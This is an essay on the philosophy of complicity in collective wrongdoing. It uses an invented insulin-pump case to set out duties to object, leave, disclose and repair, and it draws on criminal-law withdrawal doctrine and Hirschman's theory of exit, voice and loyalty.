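# What Participants in Collective Wrongdoing Owe: Objecting, Leaving, Disclosing and Repairing

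## Collective wrongdoing and the duties of those who took part

Collective wrongdoing is a wrong that many people produce together, often through an organisation. It can occur even when no single person's act is sufficient or necessary for the result. Armies, governments and companies that sell dangerous products have all committed such wrongs. Much of the philosophical writing on the subject is about whether the group, each member or nobody is to blame. A more practical question is what members ought to do once they have taken part. They may owe it to others to object, leave, tell outsiders what the organisation is doing, or repair the damage.

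A much-discussed example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945, which killed tens of thousands of civilians. About 1,000 aircraft took part, carrying some 8,000 crewmen, and Levine notes in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* that just as many people would have died if 999 had flown. Every crewman could truthfully say that he made no difference. The philosopher Christopher Kutz has done most to explain why this is a problem. In *Moral Accountability and Collective Action*, a chapter of his book *Complicity*, Kutz (2000) writes that if people answer only for the effects they produce, no individual is accountable for such harms, and since groups consist of individuals, nobody is.

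In *Complicity*, Bazargan-Forward (2017) gives a smaller case with the same structure. A villain openly collects money to hire an assassin, and hundreds of criminals send small sums that total far more than the fee. No single donation was necessary or sufficient for the murder, and a given donor's money may never have been used. Bazargan-Forward still holds that donor liable for murder, and most readers will probably agree that she cannot dismiss her part in it.

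Some wrongs seem collective in a further sense. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, points to genocide, whose wrongness seems distinct from the sum of the individual murders, so that no single killer is guilty of the genocide itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* describes an old dispute over whether the group is then a moral agent in its own right. Individualists doubt that anything apart from the members can act or deserve blame. We can ask what a navigator who took part in the bombing of Dresden owes without settling this dispute.

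A participant is anyone whose acts form part of a collective wrong, whether or not those acts changed the outcome. Calling someone a participant does not imply that they are morally responsible. Complicity is moral responsibility for one's part in a wrong that others carry out or that the participants do jointly. A warehouse worker who ships sealed crates with no way of knowing what they hold may be a participant without being complicit. Under a related doctrine in British and American criminal law, a person who intentionally aids or encourages a crime is liable for it much as if she had committed it. Moral complicity is wider, since the wrong need not be a crime.

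### Two accounts of complicity

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the political philosopher Robert Goodin base complicity on causal contribution. In their view, a person is complicit when she does something that contributes, or could contribute, to a wrong that someone else commits, and she knew or should have known this. She need not share the wrongdoer's purpose.

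Kutz bases accountability on intention. Under his Complicity Principle, a person who intends to do her part in a joint act is accountable for the wrong the group does, "independently of the actual difference I make" (quoted in Pauer-Studer 2018, *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*). In another chapter, *Complicitous Accountability*, Kutz argues that each member of the Dresden crews is accountable for the firestorm because each intended to take part in the raid.

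Lepora and Goodin differ from Kutz in vocabulary as well as substance. In *On complicity and compromise: a précis*, a summary of their book, they call people who cooperate in a wrong "co-principals", which they consider worse than being complicit, and hold each fully responsible for the outcome. Kutz calls both partners and helpers complicit. This wider usage is more convenient when discussing employees, who are often a bit of both.

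Kutz's account and Lepora and Goodin's differ substantively in marginal cases. Lawford-Smith, in *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?*, considers shoppers who buy clothes from sweatshops. Hardly any of them intend to take part in exploitation, so Kutz's account does not implicate them. Lepora and Goodin's does, because the purchases feed demand and most shoppers know roughly why the clothes are so cheap. The donor whose money was never spent is a harder case for Lepora and Goodin. She plainly meant to take part, but their account gives her a causal role only if "could contribute" is read quite broadly.

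Neither account treats complicity as settling whether someone acted badly. Lepora and Goodin hold that contributing to a wrong is always wrong in itself but may still be the best thing to do. Their example is aid agencies that fed refugees in Rwandan camps controlled by the militias responsible for the genocide. Mellema (2016), in *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, takes the stricter view that an accomplice's contribution is always blameworthy. The disagreement matters a good deal to anyone thinking of keeping a job in order to do some good in it.

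### Ana and the insulin pump

An invented case makes the duties easier to compare. Ana is one of 200 employees of a firm that sells an insulin pump. The firm's tests show that the pump will seriously overdose about 1 user in 10,000. The firm will sell 100,000 pumps, so about 10 people will be hurt. Assuming a loss of $1 million each, the damage comes to $10 million. Ana wrote part of the software, knows the test result and received a $20,000 bonus. If she left, the firm would replace her within a month.

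This is a wrong only if we also assume that the firm keeps the result from patients and their doctors. Insulin treatment carries some danger with any device, and a patient who knew about a risk of 1 in 10,000 might sensibly accept it, but these patients don't get to make that choice.

Ana is complicit on either account. She contributed to the pump and knows what it will do, which is enough for Lepora and Goodin. She also means to do her part in making and selling it, though she does not mean to hurt anyone. She might say that her job was the software and that the sales were other people's responsibility. Kutz answers this with the case of an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines. The engineer may be sceptical of the company's ends, but he keeps working with it, and for Kutz that is sufficient. An employee's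 tasks make sense only as parts of the larger project, so Ana's claim to stand apart from it does not fit her daily work.

Pauer-Studer finds this reply too psychological. Some people can separate their work from its uses without any strain, and an argument from mental incoherence has no force against them. She would ask instead whether the employee's description of her role as harmless is coherent given the standards and aims that make up the organisation. The two tests probably give the same result for Ana, but they could give different results for a colleague who easily avoids thinking about how the work is used.

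How much blame Ana deserves is a separate matter, and Lepora and Goodin offer a formula for it. The version in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary of their framework, runs:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Ana's responsibility depends on whether she acted voluntarily and on what she knew about her contribution and its wrongness. If responsibility is zero, as for a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint, so is the blame. Ana's responsibility is high, the badness is about ten serious injuries, and her shared purpose is zero if the purpose in question is harming patients. Her contribution is open to dispute. Her work was not essential to the outcome, because a replacement was a month away, but Lepora and Goodin also count contributions that would have been necessary in only some of the ways the wrong could have happened.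 Nobody can put real numbers into such a formula, but it shows that being replaceable reduces only one of the factors.

### Not joining, and what follows from having joined

The clearest duty concerning a collective wrong is not to take part in it. This duty applies before people take part, and they can usually meet it by not acting, as when they turn down a job or a contract. A remedial duty is one a person has because she has taken part, whether or not her participation has ended. Lawford-Smith draws a similar line between forward-looking obligation and responsibility after the fact, which brings obligations to make up for what one has done.

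A participant can have remedial duties without having done anything wrong by joining or contributing. Suppose Ana joined the firm and wrote her code before anyone had tested the pump. She broke no duty by joining, and nobody could fairly reproach her for the code. Once she reads the test result, though, she is knowingly a member of a firm that is about to injure people with something she helped to make, and her innocence at the start doesn't settle what she should do now. Remedial duties also differ from the duties of a bystander. A stranger who found the test report on a train would have good reason to warn somebody, but most people think that Ana has more reason, and any theory of what grounds remedial duties must explain why.

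**Voice** means trying to change an organisation's conduct by objecting, petitioning, protesting or refusing tasks. The term comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), where it covers complaints to management, to an authority above management, and to "anyone who cares to listen". Ana could write to the head of engineering, get colleagues to sign a letter, or refuse to approve the release. Voice is mainly a duty during participation, since a former employee can still protest but has no tasks left to refuse. Silence may also make someone complicit. *Silence as complicity and action as silence* (Donohue 2024) argues that people have duties concerning one another's moral deliberation. On this view, someone who knows that a colleague is sexually harassing students and doesn't report it is complicit in the harassment, even if the silence neither caused anything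 nor expressed any intention to take part. If that is right, an accountant at Ana's firm who never worked on the pump but has read the test report also has some duty to speak up.

**Exit** means ending one's membership, here mainly by resigning, either silently or with reasons made public. It ends one's participation and, according to Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, one's continuing complicity in what the group does. It can also work as a signal, because managers who see people leaving may look for the cause. Both effects are weak in Ana's case, because her code stays in the pumps after she leaves, and a firm that can fill her post in a month may not ask why she left. An alternative is staying to mitigate, which means remaining in an organisation one thinks is acting wrongly in order to make its conduct less harmful. Ana might stay because she is the person most likely to find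 and fix the fault.

**Disclosure** means giving people outside the organisation information about its conduct that they would not otherwise have. Ana could take the test result to the regulator, to doctors or to a newspaper, either as an employee or years after leaving, so this duty can apply before or after she resigns. Whistleblowing is unauthorised disclosure by a present or former member who believes the wrongdoing is serious. The definition by Near and Miceli (1985) that *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media* quotes includes former members, while Oxford University Press's *Whistleblowing* also counts reports to people inside the organisation whom the employee has no authority to contact. It is clearer to class those internal reports as voice, because going outside raises questions of confidentiality and loyalty that they mostly do not. Going outside also tends to be riskier.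 Firms have demoted and dismissed whistleblowers, and some whistleblowers have gone to prison, which leads Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, to ask whether blowing the whistle is a duty at all or something admirable beyond duty.

**Repair** means making good a wrong through acknowledgement, apology, compensation, giving up gains, and work to undo the damage or reduce the danger. Most repair comes after the harm, but Ana could start working on a recall or a patch before any patient is hurt. Cohen (2024), in *Rights and Duties of Apology*, holds that individuals and institutions sometimes have a duty to apologise, and so treats apology as a matter of justice as well as good manners. Peck and Feder (2017), in *Institutional Evils, Culpable Complicity, and Duties to Engage in Moral Repair*, consider doctors who carried out medically unnecessary "normalising" surgery on babies born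 with intersex anatomies. The doctors were following a standard of care they had been trained to trust. Peck and Feder accept that complicity is not always blameworthy, but argue that it was in this case and conclude that the doctors must apologise.

Owing compensation may require less guilt. Kelly, in *Reparative Justice*, asks who should bear a cost that somebody must bear. If the choice is between a contributor who was at fault to some degree, the victim, and members of the public who did nothing wrong, the contributor should pay, even if she is not fully morally culpable. A patient who overdosed could make that argument to Ana, who received a $20,000 bonus, without calling her a bad person.

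### Staff of frontier AI developers

People who work for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, face a harder form of the same question. Ana knows from her test result roughly how many people the pump will hurt and how, and those people will soon be identifiable. By contrast, most of the harm that critics fear from advanced AI has not happened. The critics mainly allege risk imposition, which means exposing people to a chance of harm whether or not the harm follows, and no test yields an agreed figure for that chance. It is also hard to say what repair would consist of when there is nobody yet to compensate.

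Ana's colleagues could hardly defend hiding a known overdose fault from diabetics, whatever they thought she should do about it, but serious and well-informed people do defend building frontier AI. Some expect it to do far more good than harm. Others think it is dangerous but believe the outcome will be safer with careful developers at the front than if they leave the field to careless ones. If either group is right that the work is not wrong, its staff are not complicit in anything by doing it and have no remedial duties arising from it. An employee who suspects that the defenders are mistaken has to decide what she owes before anyone can show her that there was a wrong.

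## Why taking part creates duties, and what ends them

Philosophers offer four main explanations of why Ana has more reason than a stranger to warn somebody about the pump: she contributed to the wrong, she meant to take part in it, she gained from it, or she belongs to a social process that produces it. The choice between them affects who has duties and what those duties are.

### Contribution, intention and benefit

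On the causal view, Ana owes something because her code is part of what injures the patients. Lepora and Goodin hold a version of this view. The legal philosopher John Gardner held a stricter one, on which a person is complicit in someone else's wrong only if they causally contribute to it. For Gardner, an accomplice makes a difference to the world through what the main wrongdoer does. On this view, a man who lends a burglar tools is not complicit if the burglar leaves them at home, though his failed attempt to help may still be wrong.

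If contributing to a wrong is what creates duties, the obvious duty is to take the contribution back. Ana would have to fix the code or get the firm to stop using it. The testers and salespeople whose work brought the pump to patients would have the same duty, but an intern whose code the firm scrapped before release would not.

Kutz's account does cover the intern, provided he meant to do his part in making and selling the pump. The intern has no working code to take back, but he can stop doing his part and tell his colleagues and the patients that he no longer supports the project. His duties on this account therefore seem closer to acknowledgement and apology than to engineering.

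Benefiting from a wrong can create duties even for people who took no part in it. A shareholder who never heard of the test but received a dividend from the sales gained because the firm hid the result. The natural remedy is to hand over the gain, so the duty can be no larger than that. Ana would owe up to $20,000, and an unpaid volunteer would owe nothing, however much damage the volunteer's code did. That result is hard to accept, so benefit probably works better as one ground for a duty among several. *Agency, complicity, and the responsibility to resist structural injustice* (Aragon and Jaggar 2018) reports that Gillian Brock and Hamish Russell list causal contribution, benefit and capacity to help, and think that someone with all three has a very strong duty to remedy the harm. Ana has all three, since she wrote the code, took the bonus and knows how to repair the software.

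### Responsibility without guilt

Iris Marion Young designed her account for wrongs that nobody planned. Her book *Responsibility for Justice*, published in 2011 after her death, describes structural injustice, in which social processes expose large groups of people to domination or deprivation while widening the opportunities of others. One of her examples is Sandy, a fictional woman who is about to become homeless because of the combined effects of the housing market and several other systems. Sandy has not been reckless, and no landlord has cheated her.

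We normally hold people liable for a harm if we can trace it to their acts, they intended it or were negligent, and they have no excuse such as coercion. Young thought this model fits structural injustice badly because each person's contribution is tiny and usually untraceable, hardly anyone intends the outcome, and many people have little choice about joining in. Under her **social connection model**, everyone whose actions contribute to the process that produces the injustice shares responsibility for changing it. This responsibility is mainly about the future and carries no blame, and people can meet it only by acting together.

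Aragon and Jaggar accept most of this but think Young left a gap. Showing that somebody is connected to an injustice does not show that she must do anything about it. Such connections also reach almost everyone alive, which makes the duty less urgent for any particular person. And a mainly forward-looking model makes it hard to see why the burden falls on these people and not on humanity in general. Aragon and Jaggar fill the gap with structural complicity. People are structurally complicit when they act in ways that reinforce an unjust structure, whatever they intend, and this past and present conduct gives them the duty.

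Their main example is migrant domestic work. The International Labour Organization estimated that in 2013 the world had over 67 million domestic workers, more than 11 million of them migrants. In some countries, a migrant's right to stay depends on a single employer, which makes it dangerous for her to complain. A family that pays its housekeeper generously does nothing to change those rules, and neither does one that dismisses her and does its own cleaning. Aragon and Jaggar hold that both families should work with others to reform the industry, for example by supporting domestic workers' unions or campaigning against the visa system.

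Aragon and Jaggar add that structural complicity involves no guilt but leaves people morally tainted, though it is hard to say what a taint is if nobody may reproach you for it. *Complicity in Structural Injustice*, an abstract for a conference paper, argues instead that most people who take part without working for reform are failing in a political duty but are not complicit. The disagreement is partly about words, since everyone involved thinks participants should work for reform. Aragon and Jaggar do seem right that Young needs a reason for singling out participants, and the obvious reason is what participants have done.

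The managers of Ana's firm decided to hide a test result, so this is not a case of structural injustice, and Young would judge them by the ordinary standard of liability. Her model would apply if, say, every pump maker skimped on testing because insurers paid only for the cheapest device and no single firm could afford to stop.

### "It would have happened anyway"

Like a member of the Dresden crews, Ana can say that she made no difference. Written out in full, her argument is:

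1. If Ana had not worked on the pump, another programmer would have written similar code and it would have hurt the same patients.
2. So Ana's work made no difference to their injuries.
3. A person who makes no difference to a harm does not contribute to it.
4. A person who does not contribute to a harm is not to blame for it.
5. A person who is not to blame for a harm owes nothing on account of it.
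6. So Ana owes nothing.

Premise 1 is a factual claim, and people in Ana's position tend to assume it too readily. Another programmer might have noticed the fault. But suppose Premise 1 is true.

Lepora and Goodin would reject premise 3, because a person can contribute to a harm that would have happened anyway. If two people each pour a fatal dose of poison into the same cup, the victim would have died even if only one of them had done so, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither contributed to the death. Likewise, Ana wrote the code that overdoses the patients, regardless of what someone else might have written in her place.

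Gardner attacked premise 2. He considered an arms dealer who says that somebody else would sell the weapons if he didn't. Gardner replied that the dealer has added his own sales and removed a competitor's, and that he can't subtract one from the other, because he has to answer for his own deals in a way that he doesn't for his competitor's. The dealer could justify his deals by pointing to the competitor's, but only if he went into the business to prevent them, which he plainly did not. Ana can't use this justification if she took the job for the salary, but she could if she had taken it to keep out a careless programmer whose code would have injured 100 people instead of 10.

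Gardner's argument shows that Ana has something to justify, but not how much she owes. Her patients may also find it strange that the answer depends on her motives, when their injuries are the same either way.

Kutz can accept the first three premises and reject premise 4, since he thinks intending to take part is enough. So the intern whose code was scrapped can answer Gardner, but not Kutz, by saying that he contributed nothing. Anyone who grounds the duty in benefit will reject premise 5, because Ana has the $20,000 whether or not she is to blame. Young also rejects premise 5, because she thinks people can be responsible for changing something without being guilty of it.

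In *The social creation of morality and complicity in collective harms*, Williams (2018) considers people who drive, fly and heat their homes, meaning no harm and making no discernible difference to the climate. He argues that by living in the usual way they lend moral support to arrangements that do enormous damage. Similarly, he argues that doing your job in a decent organisation helps to uphold a worthwhile arrangement, but the same work can become complicity if others betray the organisation's purpose. This argument would implicate nearly everyone at Ana's firm, including the people who run the payroll, but it offers much less guidance on what any of them should do.

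The claim that a replaceable employee achieves nothing by resigning is related to the argument about making no difference, but it concerns the future and needs a separate answer.

### Owing repair without deserving blame

Premise 5 conflates whether Ana is to blame with whether she should help to put things right. Blame depends on her knowledge, aims and freedom to refuse, but whether she should help also depends on whose work did the damage, who gained from it and who can fix it. If a driver's brakes fail without warning and she flattens a neighbour's fence, she deserves no blame, but most of us would still think badly of her if she drove off and left the neighbour to deal with it. In some cases the law of civil wrongs goes further and imposes strict liability, under which a person has to pay even if they were not negligent and intended no harm.

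Suppose Ana had left the firm before anyone tested the pump, and she now hears about the fault from a former colleague. She could not have known about it when she wrote the code, so on Lepora and Goodin's formula her blame is zero. But she is one of the few people who could find the faulty line quickly, and if a patient asked her to spend a weekend looking for it, refusing would be rather shabby. By contrast, the donor who sent money for an assassin deserves a great deal of blame, but because nobody spent the money, she may have almost nothing to compensate.

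Young had a practical reason for separating responsibility from blame. People who feel accused become defensive and think about themselves instead of the injustice. Separating the two is probably good advice for reforming a housing market, but it suits Ana's firm less well, because managers who hid a dangerous result would get off lightly if they were told only that everybody shares responsibility for the future.

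Williams doubts that blame, compensation or apology really fits a case like climate change, where people have few ways of avoiding participation, though he also finds pleas of innocence unconvincing. Ana's case is easier because she could have worked somewhere else, and because the firm can find out who its patients are and so could compensate them. That still leaves open how to divide the cost among people who deserve different amounts of blame.

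### Hiding a wrong, or profiting from it

Gardner noted that people can also compound a wrong after it has happened, by profiting from it or helping to conceal it. If a country uses slave labour to build its roads and ports, a multinational company that exploits the cheap infrastructure is arguably committing a wrong of its own, even though it has not enslaved anybody. Lawyers and philosophers sometimes call this complicity after the fact. Gardner thought the label could mislead, and he distinguished such cases from those in which the accomplice helps to bring about the wrong.

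People who join late can commit this kind of wrong. Suppose the firm hires Ben after it has sold its last pump, and a manager tells him to file the test report where no patient's lawyer will find it. Ben had no part in the ten overdoses. But if he obeys, he commits a new wrong against the patients, because they won't learn why they fell ill and will probably never be able to claim compensation. What he then owes depends on how much harm the hiding does, which is less than the pump did but might still be considerable.

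Ben's case involves an act, whereas Ana may simply say nothing. Gardner held that merely failing to stop someone else's wrong can make a person an accomplice, but he thought it often doesn't, because people are usually better placed to prevent their own wrongs than other people's, and intervening tends to demand more of them and achieve less. Much therefore depends on how well placed the silent person is. Ana has read the report, understands the code and knows that patients are still wearing the pump. If she resigns and keeps quiet, it is hard to see her silence as minding her own business, and she can't excuse it by saying that her part ended on her last day. Arguably, she fails again each month that she could warn people and doesn't.

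### How an accomplice withdraws in criminal law

Criminal courts have had to decide quite precisely what it takes to stop being an accomplice. In the United States, the starting point is the Model Penal Code, a model statute that many states have drawn on. Under section 2.06(6)(c), a person is not an accomplice if he ends his complicity before the offence and also does one of three things:

- he wholly deprives his earlier help of its effectiveness;
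- he gives the police timely warning; or
- he otherwise makes a proper effort to prevent the offence.

In *The State of New Hampshire v. Paul Formella* (2008), the Supreme Court of New Hampshire applied a state law with the same wording. Formella, a high-school student, met others who were about to steal mathematics exams from the third floor of their school. He and two friends agreed to act as lookouts and to shout a question about a maths book if anybody came. They checked for people on the way to their lockers, decided that the theft was wrong, and left. The thieves did not know this and carried on. Formella waited for them in the car park, and afterwards they all shared the questions.

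The court upheld his conviction. Even if he had ended his part before the theft, he had done nothing to undo the encouragement he gave by agreeing to keep watch, and the thieves still believed that somebody was guarding them. The judges required him only to show the thieves that he was withdrawing, early enough for them to do the same; he did not have to stop the theft.

Justice Dalianis, concurring, drew on the commentary by the Code's drafters, who thought that what an accomplice must do to withdraw depends on the help he gave. Someone who has only encouraged a crime may be able to cancel the encouragement by objecting in time. Someone who has supplied weapons has to "get back the arms", not just announce his withdrawal. Sometimes an accomplice can undo his help only by preventing the crime itself, so the drafters allowed him to go to the police instead.

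States have adjusted the standard. Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Liability for conduct of another; exemption from complicity* (1972) replaces the Code's "proper effort" with "reasonable effort". New York's stricter rule, in the New York State Senate's *Renunciation*, requires the defendant to have given up his criminal purpose voluntarily and completely, withdrawn before the offence, and made a substantial effort to prevent it.

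English judges developed their rules case by case, and they have focused more on what the accomplice communicates. In *Regina v Becerra and Cooper* (1975), Becerra had given Cooper a knife to use if anyone threatened to identify them. When trouble came, Becerra said "Come on, let's go" and climbed out of the window, and Cooper killed a man. The Court of Appeal held that withdrawing so late required something "vastly different and vastly more effective". But in a 1984 burglary case, the court allowed the appeal of a man who said he had withdrawn before his partner entered the flat, because the trial judge had wrongly told the jury that informing the partner was not enough.

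Staying away is not enough either. The defendant in *Regina v Rook* (1993) had helped with a planned murder but did not turn up on the day, and the court did not accept his absence as an unequivocal message that he had withdrawn. In *Regina v Robinson* (2000), Lord Justice Otton explained that the purpose of communicating withdrawal is to give the others a chance to stop. He allowed an exception where communication is not practicable or reasonable, as when a man in a spontaneous fight throws down his weapon and moves away before the fatal blows. According to a 2004 judgment quoted in *R v Gallant* (2008), disengagement is a question of fact and degree. In *Regina v Mitchell and Another* (2008), the court approved a direction that required some overt sign of withdrawal.

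England also has a separate offence, under the Serious Crime Act 2007, of intentionally doing something capable of assisting or encouraging a crime. A person commits this offence as soon as he does the act, and changing his mind later does not undo it. So under English law he can escape responsibility for the crime that follows but still be responsible for having offered the help.

### Does Ana withdraw by resigning?

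Ana is probably not an accomplice to any crime under the Model Penal Code, which requires an accomplice to have the purpose of promoting or facilitating the offence. The rules on withdrawal are still a useful model because judges wrote them for people who have already helped and now want to stop.

If she resigns without giving a reason, she is in roughly the same position as Formella in the car park, and she fails under both systems. She has stopped taking part, but her code works just as well without her, and her managers have learned nothing that might make them reconsider.

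Suppose instead that Ana resigns before the pump goes on sale and tells the managers that she is leaving because it will overdose people. An English court might accept this from someone who had only agreed to help. But Ana has already supplied the software, much as Becerra supplied the knife, and *Becerra* suggests that she must do more the closer the harm is. Under the Code, undoing her contribution would mean getting the faulty software out of the pumps. She can't do that alone, and secretly deleting the code could be illegal and could endanger anyone already wearing a pump. Her remaining options, neither of which requires her to resign, are to warn the authorities or make some other proper effort, such as giving the firm a working fix and pressing it to delay the release.

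The analogy is weaker on timing, because a theft happens once, whereas the firm sells pumps for years. If Ana goes to the regulator after the firm has sold 40,000 of its 100,000 pumps, and the regulator stops further sales, she will have helped prevent about six injuries. The pumps already in use will still cause about four unless the firm repairs or recalls them. If the regulator ignores her, she has still done what the criminal law would require, since a timely warning does not have to succeed. But a patient who is overdosed the following year might reasonably care more about whether Ana will help find the fault.

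How long her duties last depends on what grounds them. If the ground is causal contribution, she has a duty to repair for as long as her code is running in patients' pumps, so a patch would do more to end it than resigning would. Leaving matters more on Kutz's account, because she no longer intends to do her part in what the firm does next. If the firm releases a second model with the same fault, she has no part in that decision, though she remains accountable for the first model. Her duty to give up the bonus lasts until she no longer has the money, whether or not she still works there.

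## Hirschman's theory of exit and voice

If Ana objects or resigns, her managers may or may not fix the pump. Albert Hirschman's 1970 book is the usual starting point for working out which response an organisation is likely to heed. Hirschman was studying how firms, associations and states recover after their performance gets worse, not guilt or duty.

Hirschman assumed that every organisation slips from time to time and that managers can repair many of these lapses if they learn of them early enough. They can learn that something is wrong through exit, when people leave and sales or membership fall, or through voice, when people complain to them directly. Economists had concentrated on exit and political scientists on voice, and Hirschman thought each group's account was incomplete.

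Exit is useful only in moderation. If every customer left at the first lapse, the firm would go bankrupt before it could fix the problem, and if nobody left, the managers would have no reason to look for one. Hirschman thought a firm does best with a mixture of alert customers, whose departure warns the managers, and inert ones, whose money pays for the repairs. Exit can also fail completely when all the suppliers are equally bad, because each firm gains its rivals' disgruntled customers as fast as it loses its own, and none of them notices a problem.

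### Who speaks up, and who leaves first

According to Hirschman, whether a member who could leave will stay and object depends on her willingness to give up the certainty of exit for an uncertain improvement and on her estimate of her own influence.

Suppose Ana values a job elsewhere at 50, staying in the firm as it is at 20, and staying in a reformed firm at 100. If objecting wouldn't harm her and she has to choose now, staying is better for her when the chance of reform is above 37.5%, since 20 + (0.375 × 80) = 50. A colleague who thinks the managers never listen will put the chance much lower and leave. In practice, Ana could object first and resign later. Hirschman noted that exit is often a last resort because a customer who has left usually can no longer complain from inside.

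The people who would complain best are often the first to leave. Hirschman came across this in Nigeria, where the railways were doing badly and competition from lorries for long-distance freight had not forced them to improve. The shippers who most needed a reliable service had switched to lorries, so the railways lost the customers who would have complained most. Similarly, if a state school gets worse, the parents who care most about education may move their children to private schools, leaving behind parents who are less likely to press for better teaching. The same could happen at Ana's firm if its most careful engineers find the pump intolerable and take jobs elsewhere.

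In a 1974 article, also called *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman described his earlier advocacy of voice as "too timid". He had treated complaining as a burden that people try to avoid, but the protests after the American invasion of Cambodia in 1970 reminded him that people sometimes find it fulfilling. He expected this mainly where the public interest is at stake. Drivers tend to protest when they learn that a car is unsafe, whereas they buy a different one if they only dislike its styling. He also pointed to American universities, which had begun to use their votes as shareholders to challenge companies over pollution and racial discrimination instead of selling their shares, the normal response to bad management.

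The same article discusses markets in which sellers know far more than buyers, such as the market for medicines. Hirschman reported the economist Kenneth Arrow's view that such sellers need ethical codes, including rules about disclosing information, because neither exit nor voice gives buyers much protection. Ana's patients are in this position because they can't switch pumps or complain over an overdose fault they don't know exists. Only people inside the firm can respond to the fault.

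### What loyalty does

Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, is an attachment that delays exit and makes voice more likely. It need not be blind, and a loyal member often stays because she expects that she or somebody else can get the organisation back on course.

Hirschman drew a diagram of how such a member behaves as her disagreement with the organisation grows, with disagreement on the horizontal axis and the amount of voice on the vertical one. Suppose we measure disagreement from 0 to 10, and that Ana is loyal to the firm while her colleague Carl has no attachment to it at all. The numbers are invented, but the order of events is Hirschman's:

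1. From 0 to 4, Ana objects more as she disagrees more.
2. At 4, Carl leaves. Ana stays, but she is now unhappy about belonging to the firm, so the curve gets steeper and each further disagreement makes her object harder than before.
3. At 7, she threatens to resign. The curve jumps, because the threat adds force to everything else she says.
4. At 9, she resigns, and her voice as a member ends.

Hirschman suggested measuring loyalty by how far a member stays past the point where someone without loyalty would have left. Ana's loyalty is 5 points if we count up to her resignation, or 3 if we count up to her threat.

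This kind of attachment matters most when it seems least reasonable, such as when a nearly identical firm across the road is hiring. Ana then has no obvious reason to stay and argue, but without some loyalty everyone who cared about patients would move there. But Hirschman recognised that organisations often cultivate loyalty to discourage complaints as well as departures. A firm whose staff see criticism as betrayal gets very little of the benefit he described.

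The diagram also shows why exit has two opposite effects on voice. Easy exit makes members less willing to do the work of objecting, but the possibility of leaving makes their objections more effective. Hirschman concluded that voice works best when exit is possible but not too easy or attractive. He therefore expected members of political parties to have more say in a two-party system, where the other party is too different to be tempting, than in a system with several similar parties. He later accepted a correction from the historian Val Lorwin, who pointed out that parties in Belgium and the Netherlands are divided by religion and language as well as by left and right, so they can differ widely even when there are many of them.

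Penalties for leaving can also weaken voice. If a firm punishes people who resign, and might punish anyone who talks about resigning, Ana will keep quiet about it. Her threat then moves to the right in the diagram and may never come. Making it hard to join has a more complicated effect. Hirschman thought that people who had struggled to join would be slow to admit that the organisation was getting worse, but might then fight hard to show that joining had been worthwhile.

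A **boycott** combines exit and voice. Customers leave to change a policy and promise to come back if it changes. They often have no other supplier and have to do without in the meantime, which limits how long they can continue. A strike works in much the same way for employees.

### Does power come from being able to leave?

Hirschman never turned his theory into a formal model, and political scientists who have done so disagree with him about what makes voice effective. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder 2017) describes a government that has taken something worth 1 from a citizen, for example by raising a tax. The citizen can leave, complain or put up with it. "Leaving" covers anything that withdraws her support, such as moving her money or voting for someone else. If she complains, the government either gives back what it took or ignores her. If it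 ignores her, she decides whether to leave or stay.

Let *E* be what leaving is worth to her compared with putting up with the loss, which counts as 0. Let *c* be the cost of complaining, which might include losing her job, and let *L* be what her continued support is worth to the government. Both *c* and *L* are above 0. We can solve the game by starting at the end:

- If the government ignores her complaint, she leaves only if *E* > 0.
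- If *E* ≤ 0, the government knows she will stay. It gets 1 + *L* by ignoring her and only *L* by giving in, so it ignores her.
- If *E* > 0, ignoring her means losing her. The government gets 1 by ignoring her and *L* by giving in, so it gives in only if *L* > 1.
- If she expects it to give in, complaining is worth 1 − *c* to her. She complains if this is at least as much as *E*, and otherwise simply leaves.

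So she complains and gets her way only if *L* > 1 and 0 < *E* ≤ 1 − *c*. With *E* = 0.3, *c* = 0.2 and *L* = 1.5, she complains and gets a payoff of 0.8. If *L* falls to 0.5, she leaves without complaining. If instead *E* falls to −0.3, she stays and doesn't complain, however much the government needs her.

Clark and colleagues call that last response loyalty. Hirschman used the word for attachment, but their loyal citizen accepts the loss because she is powerless to do anything else. They also warn that power is hard to infer from behaviour. A citizen may be silent because nobody would listen to her, or because she is so important that the government never provokes her. Their example of such importance is the Wallenberg family, which controlled about 40% of the Swedish stock market and could move its capital abroad. Even Social Democratic governments kept taxes on invested capital low without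 the family having to complain.

If we put Ana's firm in the government's place, she has little leverage in the model. She may have a good job offer, which makes *E* positive, but the firm can replace her in a month, so *L* is tiny and her managers can let her leave. The whole software team might be worth more to the firm than hiding the test result, provided its members could credibly threaten to leave together. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff made such a threat in 2023.

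The political theorist Mark Warren draws a more hopeful conclusion from a similar premise. He argued in 2011 that voice favours people with time, education and organisation, particularly in large institutions, and that for everyone else the real alternative to voice is silence. He would therefore give ordinary people an affordable way out, such as vouchers that let parents choose a school. A voucher gives a family influence only if losing that family matters to the school. If the school has a waiting list, *L* is low, and the voucher lets the family leave but gives it little influence.

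Both arguments say little about how people come to act together. Clark and colleagues explicitly set this aside and assume that groups either face no such problem or have already solved it. But whether people can leave affects whether they form a group. The political scientist Luis Medina imagines a dictator considering raising the price of water fivefold. People can't do without water or buy it elsewhere, so each has a strong reason to join a protest. People who have been stuck in the same place for years also tend to know one another, which makes organising easier. And the dictator doesn't know how much they will bear, so the first signs of unrest may make him back down well before anyone can overthrow him. In the formal model, voice can't have this effect because the government already knows everything about the citizen.

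If this is right, people have influence both when leaving is very easy and when it is nearly impossible. They have the least influence in between, where leaving is too hard for most of them but the few who might have led a protest can still leave. This fits poorly with Hirschman's proposition that voice works best when exit is possible but not too easy. Many salaried employees are probably in this middle range.

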